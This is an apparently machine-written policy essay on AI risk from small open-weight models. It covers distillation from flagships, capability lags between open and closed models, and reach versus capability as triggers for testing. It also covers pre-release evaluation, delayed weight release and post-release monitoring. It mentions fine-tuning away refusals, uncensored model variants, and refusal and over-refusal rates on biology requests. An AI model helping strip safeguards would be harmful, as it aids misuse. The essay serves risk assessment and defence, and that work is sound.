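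The biological evidence mostly concerns larger models. All 13 open models in Reflection's comparison scored between 48 and 61 per cent on the pathogen test, against 31 per cent for human experts. Most are far too large for a home computer, so their scores are weak evidence about an 8B model. Amazon's *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) compares models from different tiers, although all are closed. Nova 2.0 Lite, from a cheaper tier, scored 71 per cent on questions about hazardous chemistry, while the older and larger Nova Premier scored 66. On hazardous biology they scored about 82 and 84 respectively. Safety tests on an old flagship may therefore not cover a newer, smaller model.

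Answering questions is also different from helping someone carry out an attack. Reflection gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus using either Beam or Kimi K3. Seventeen scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56 points. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices meaningful help.

That conclusion is too strong for a trial with ten people per model. If one novice in 50 could benefit greatly, a group of ten would include no such person 82 per cent of the time. Such rare successes matter more as more people use a model.

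### How flagships pass their abilities to small models

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. The developer has the teacher write out its reasoning and answers for a large set of questions, removes the poor answers, and fine-tunes the student to reproduce the rest. The student learns much of the teacher's way of solving problems at a fraction of the teacher's training cost.

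DeepSeek used this method in January 2025 to make six smaller models from R1. Epoch AI, a research group, collected scores that show the effect on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 47 per cent and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 62. In May 2025 DeepSeek distilled an updated R1 into an 8B Qwen3 model, which scored 61. Some of the 8B model's gain came from a better starting model, but it nearly matched the earlier 32B model's score within four months.

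Distillation probably passes on reasoning better than it passes on facts, because a small model has less room to store them. OpenAI's two open-weight models have similar results in mathematics but a wide gap on factual questions. Distilled models may therefore gain more skill at coding than knowledge of obscure pathogens. A small model connected to the web could look up some of the facts it lacks.

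Lambert and Brand report that by May 2026, R1 had 24.8 million downloads, while two smaller models distilled from it, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and the 70B, had 24.7 million and 4.6 million. Smaller models therefore account for more than half of the downloads of models that carry R1's abilities. If someone misuses one of these smaller models, the harm results partly from the release of R1 and should not be attributed entirely to the smaller size.

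Withholding the small variants of an open model wouldn't stop others from making small versions, because anyone with enough hardware to run the flagship can generate answers with it and train a smaller model on them. Commey also lists distillation of a hosted model as one way adversaries can get a substitute for a closed model.

#### How long the process takes

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In August 2025, it had estimated that models that fit on one gaming GPU match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. A more recent comparison in its data fits that range. Qwen3.5's 35B model, released in February 2026, scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index of overall capability, while Claude Opus 4.1, from the previous August, scored 144.7. Qwen3.5's 397B flagship scored 146.1. The margins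 of error are several points wide, so the 35B model may be anywhere from slightly better to clearly worse than either of the other two.

Epoch AI warns that real-world lags may be longer, because small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't train for. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that two leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 and 5 months earlier. In 2025 it had estimated the lag at 6 to 10 months.

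On these figures, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed flagship could reach open flagships in four to ten months and models that run on home computers in roughly a year. These are lags in average performance, so a particular ability could spread faster or more slowly. Still, a worrying result for a flagship is an early warning about the small models that will follow it.

### Should scrutiny follow reach or capability?

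Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) make the case for reach in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission's research service. Their main concern is bias in ordinary use. If a chatbot with millions of users tends to favour one side of a political question, small effects on each person could add up to a large effect on society. Even a model without frontier abilities could do this. They accept that reach alone doesn't plausibly cause catastrophes, but think its harms are almost certainly happening already. They propose reach as one criterion among several, not as a replacement for capability.

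Anthropic's call for testing all "sufficiently capable" models puts capability first. So did the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose four main categories of systemic risk all came from frontier capabilities. Supporters of this approach can argue that testing takes scarce expertise, which should go to the models that could do the most damage. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a criterion based on reach could burden more companies and dilute the focus on the most critical risks.

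A capability threshold can exempt a model that causes a very large number of small harms. If it is based on parameter count, it can also go out of date, because next year's small models may fall below it yet have the abilities that justified testing this year's flagship. A threshold based on measured ability would still cover them.

A recital to the EU AI Act, quoted by Röttger and colleagues, describes systemic risk as growing with both a model's capabilities and its reach. Annex XIII lists criteria for the European Commission to consider when it decides whether a model poses systemic risk. They include benchmark results and autonomy, but also the number of registered end-users and whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. The Act presumes such an impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

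These rules suit hosted models better than downloaded ones. People can run an open-weight model without registering with its developer, and they can pass copies to others. Röttger and colleagues reject Hugging Face downloads as a measure of reach because downloads don't show how many people use a model each month, or how many of them are in the EU. They propose instead that companies offering a model through an app or API report its monthly users.

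The proposal leaves out people who run a model only for themselves, on the grounds that they are unlikely to add much to the count towards a threshold in the millions. That may be wrong for the most popular small models. Llama 3.1 had 120 million pulls on Ollama by October 2026, and if only 5 per cent of these came from separate users, it would have 6 million users worldwide. The omission also matters more for misuse than for bias, because no host can intervene when a model runs on a private computer.

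Using both reach and capability as triggers for testing is the most sensible option, provided they lead to different tests. Wide reach is a reason to check for fraud, sexual imagery, bias and weak safeguards. High capability is a reason to check for help with weapons and serious cyberattacks. A popular 1B model then wouldn't need an expensive biological trial, but a flagship model would, even if few people used it.

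### What to test before release

Testing the flagship first makes sense because it sets the upper limit for most abilities in its generation. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main methods: automated tests, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, and trials that measure how much a model helps people. For an open release, the developer should also test a version fine-tuned to remove refusals, since others will make one and tests of the original model measure only the harm from users who leave its safeguards in place.

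A small variant needs its own capability tests when it comes from a newer generation than the last flagship tested, or when it matches that flagship on ordinary benchmarks. Automated tests take little computing time at this size. García-Carrasco and colleagues ran 360 attempts with 12 model versions in about 100 hours on a single GPU, or roughly eight hours per version. A developer could also distil its flagship into an 8B model before release and test the result to get some idea of what others will soon be able to make.

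Each size's safeguards also need checking, because the same training can produce different behaviour at different sizes. When Reflection applied one safety recipe to models of 100B and 501B, the larger one wrongly refused about half as many harmless requests but did slightly worse on harmful ones, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Refusals won't stop a determined group, which can remove them, but they may stop an opportunist who wants a quick answer. They therefore matter most in a model that many people will use unmodified. Refusal rates vary widely between models. In Reflection's tests, Beam refused 65 per cent of high-risk biological requests, but ten of the 13 open models refused 36 per cent or fewer.

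If the tests find a dangerous ability, the developer can delay the weights and give defenders early access. Commey points out that this helps only if the defenders finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Under the model's assumptions, the chance of that is:

chance = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × τ))

μ is the defenders' rate of deployment, λ is the adversaries' rate of finding a substitute, and τ is the length of the delay in years. If defenders need three months on average (μ = 4) and λ is 0.95, a six-month delay works 74 per cent of the time. An 11-day delay works 11 per cent of the time. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of its launch, although anyone could use the hosted model during that period, so it wasn't a head start reserved for defenders.

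### What to monitor afterwards

After an open release, a developer can still track where the model goes. Downloads by size, quantized copies, uncensored versions and distilled models are all partly visible on hubs, and hosts can count their users. Counts of uncensored versions are especially useful because they relate to the fraction of people who may misuse a model, which total downloads don't measure.

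Reports of misuse should record the model's exact version and size. Few do, which is a major reason the expected-harm formula has no reliable inputs. Security companies and incident databases are better placed than developers to collect this information, but developers can ask for it and publish ways to identify their models.

Developers should also repeat their capability tests as tools improve, because better software around a released model can make it more capable even though its weights stay the same. Before its open release, OpenAI considered how much the model's performance might improve with stronger methods, and how easily other people could apply them. If developers find a serious problem in a later test, they can warn defenders and ask hubs and hosts to remove the model. They can also hold back their next model, including any small variant that would bring the same ability to many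 more people.
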